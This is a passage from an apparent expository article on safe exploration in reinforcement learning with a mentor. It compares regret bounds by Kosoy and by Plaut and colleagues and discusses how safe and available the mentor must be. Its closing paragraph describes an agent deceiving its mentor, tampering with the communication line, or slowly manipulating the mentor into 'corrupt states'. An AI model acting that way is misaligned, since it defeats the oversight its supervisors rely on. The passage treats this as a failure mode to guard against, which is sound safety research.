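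| The agent of Plaut and colleagues | MDPs with infinitely many states and local generalization | The mentor | The start |

Only the two regret bounds fully replace the assumption of recoverability, because they guarantee sublinear regret, which traps otherwise make impossible. Kosoy's bound is stronger, since her agent approaches the best policy even if its mentor is mediocre, but it requires a complete list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Plaut and colleagues need no such list, but their agent can be only about as good as its mentor.

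### How safe the mentor has to be

The agent designed by Plaut and colleagues does nearly as well as its mentor, but the mentor doesn't have to be safe. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake at each step has about a 37% chance of surviving a million steps. An agent with the same odds has no regret relative to the mentor, even though it is more likely than not to be destroyed in that time.

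A mentor with even a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal slip doesn't meet Kosoy's condition. The agent checks only whether the mentor might take an action, not how often, so the fatal action passes the check if every remaining hypothesis allows for the slip. The agent then takes that action whenever the hypothesis it has drawn recommends it, and could run a much higher risk than the mentor. Having the agent ignore actions the mentor takes very rarely would be a natural fix, but Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover it.

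The mentor must also take the best action now and then, which is a strong requirement when the mentor can hardly do the task. With ten hypotheses and $\eta = 0.01$, the agent delegates about 2,300 times if the mentor takes the best action with probability $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the mentor finds it only once in a million attempts, the estimate rises to 230 million.

A mentor can also avoid a danger without recognising it. Cohen and Hutter warn that people may never take some disastrous sequence of actions only because it is too complex for them to stumble on, and that they might approve it if the agent proposed it. Such a mentor is safe as a demonstrator but not as a supervisor who steps in when something looks wrong. Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of supervision the better solution when the mentor can spot risks as they arise, because it otherwise leaves the agent undisturbed.

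### Whether help arrives in time

In all of these models, the mentor answers in the same step that the agent asks. A surgeon standing beside a surgical robot may come close to this, but a driver reading a book might take two seconds to look up, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in that time. When the mentor's answer is delayed, the agent has to foresee that it will need help and ask while waiting is still safe, and the theorems don't cover how it could do this.

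The mentor can't leave for good either. Even if the agent asks less and less often, it can still ask infinitely many questions. For example, an agent that asks with probability $1/\ln t$ at step $t$ meets the condition proved for Mentee, but still asks on about 7% of steps around step one million and 5% around step one billion. The remaining questions may also be the most important, because the agent asks when it meets something unfamiliar. Cohen and colleagues compare mentoring with parenting, in which adults keep a child's surroundings safe enough that the child may break an arm but not a neck. Parents eventually stop supervising, and by then the child should be able to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. There is no comparable theorem for when an agent has reached that point.

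The agent also has to notice that it needs help. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm requires exact distances between states, a requirement they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. If the detector misclassifies a single unfamiliar state as familiar, the agent may take a fatal action without asking. Because a mentor won't always be available, they suggest studying agents that learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as a person might after food poisoning.

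### States the mentor would never have reached

A mentor who drives carefully rarely skids and may not know how to steer out of a skid. If the agent skids and then asks for help, the mentor's advice may be useless. Kosoy's definition rules this out by requiring the mentor to be sane in every state, including those the mentor would always have avoided.

The proof by Plaut and colleagues partly avoids the difficulty. The agent makes few mistakes and each adds little risk, so over a long enough run, the states it visits are about as likely as they would be under the mentor. It therefore seldom needs advice about a situation the mentor would never have caused. This doesn't hold for an agent that improves on its mentor, because doing better usually means going where the mentor wouldn't have gone. For example, a mentor who drives at 50 kilometres per hour can't be expected to know what is safe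 at 150.

The agent can also make the mentor's answers worthless, for example by deceiving the mentor or tampering with the line of communication. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for such "corrupt states", in which the mentor's behaviour no longer carries relevant information. If these states are treated as traps that a sane mentor never enters, the agent can learn to avoid them like any other trap. This works only if the mentor avoids, knowingly or not, every action that leads to such a state, including slow manipulation in which no single step looks harmful.
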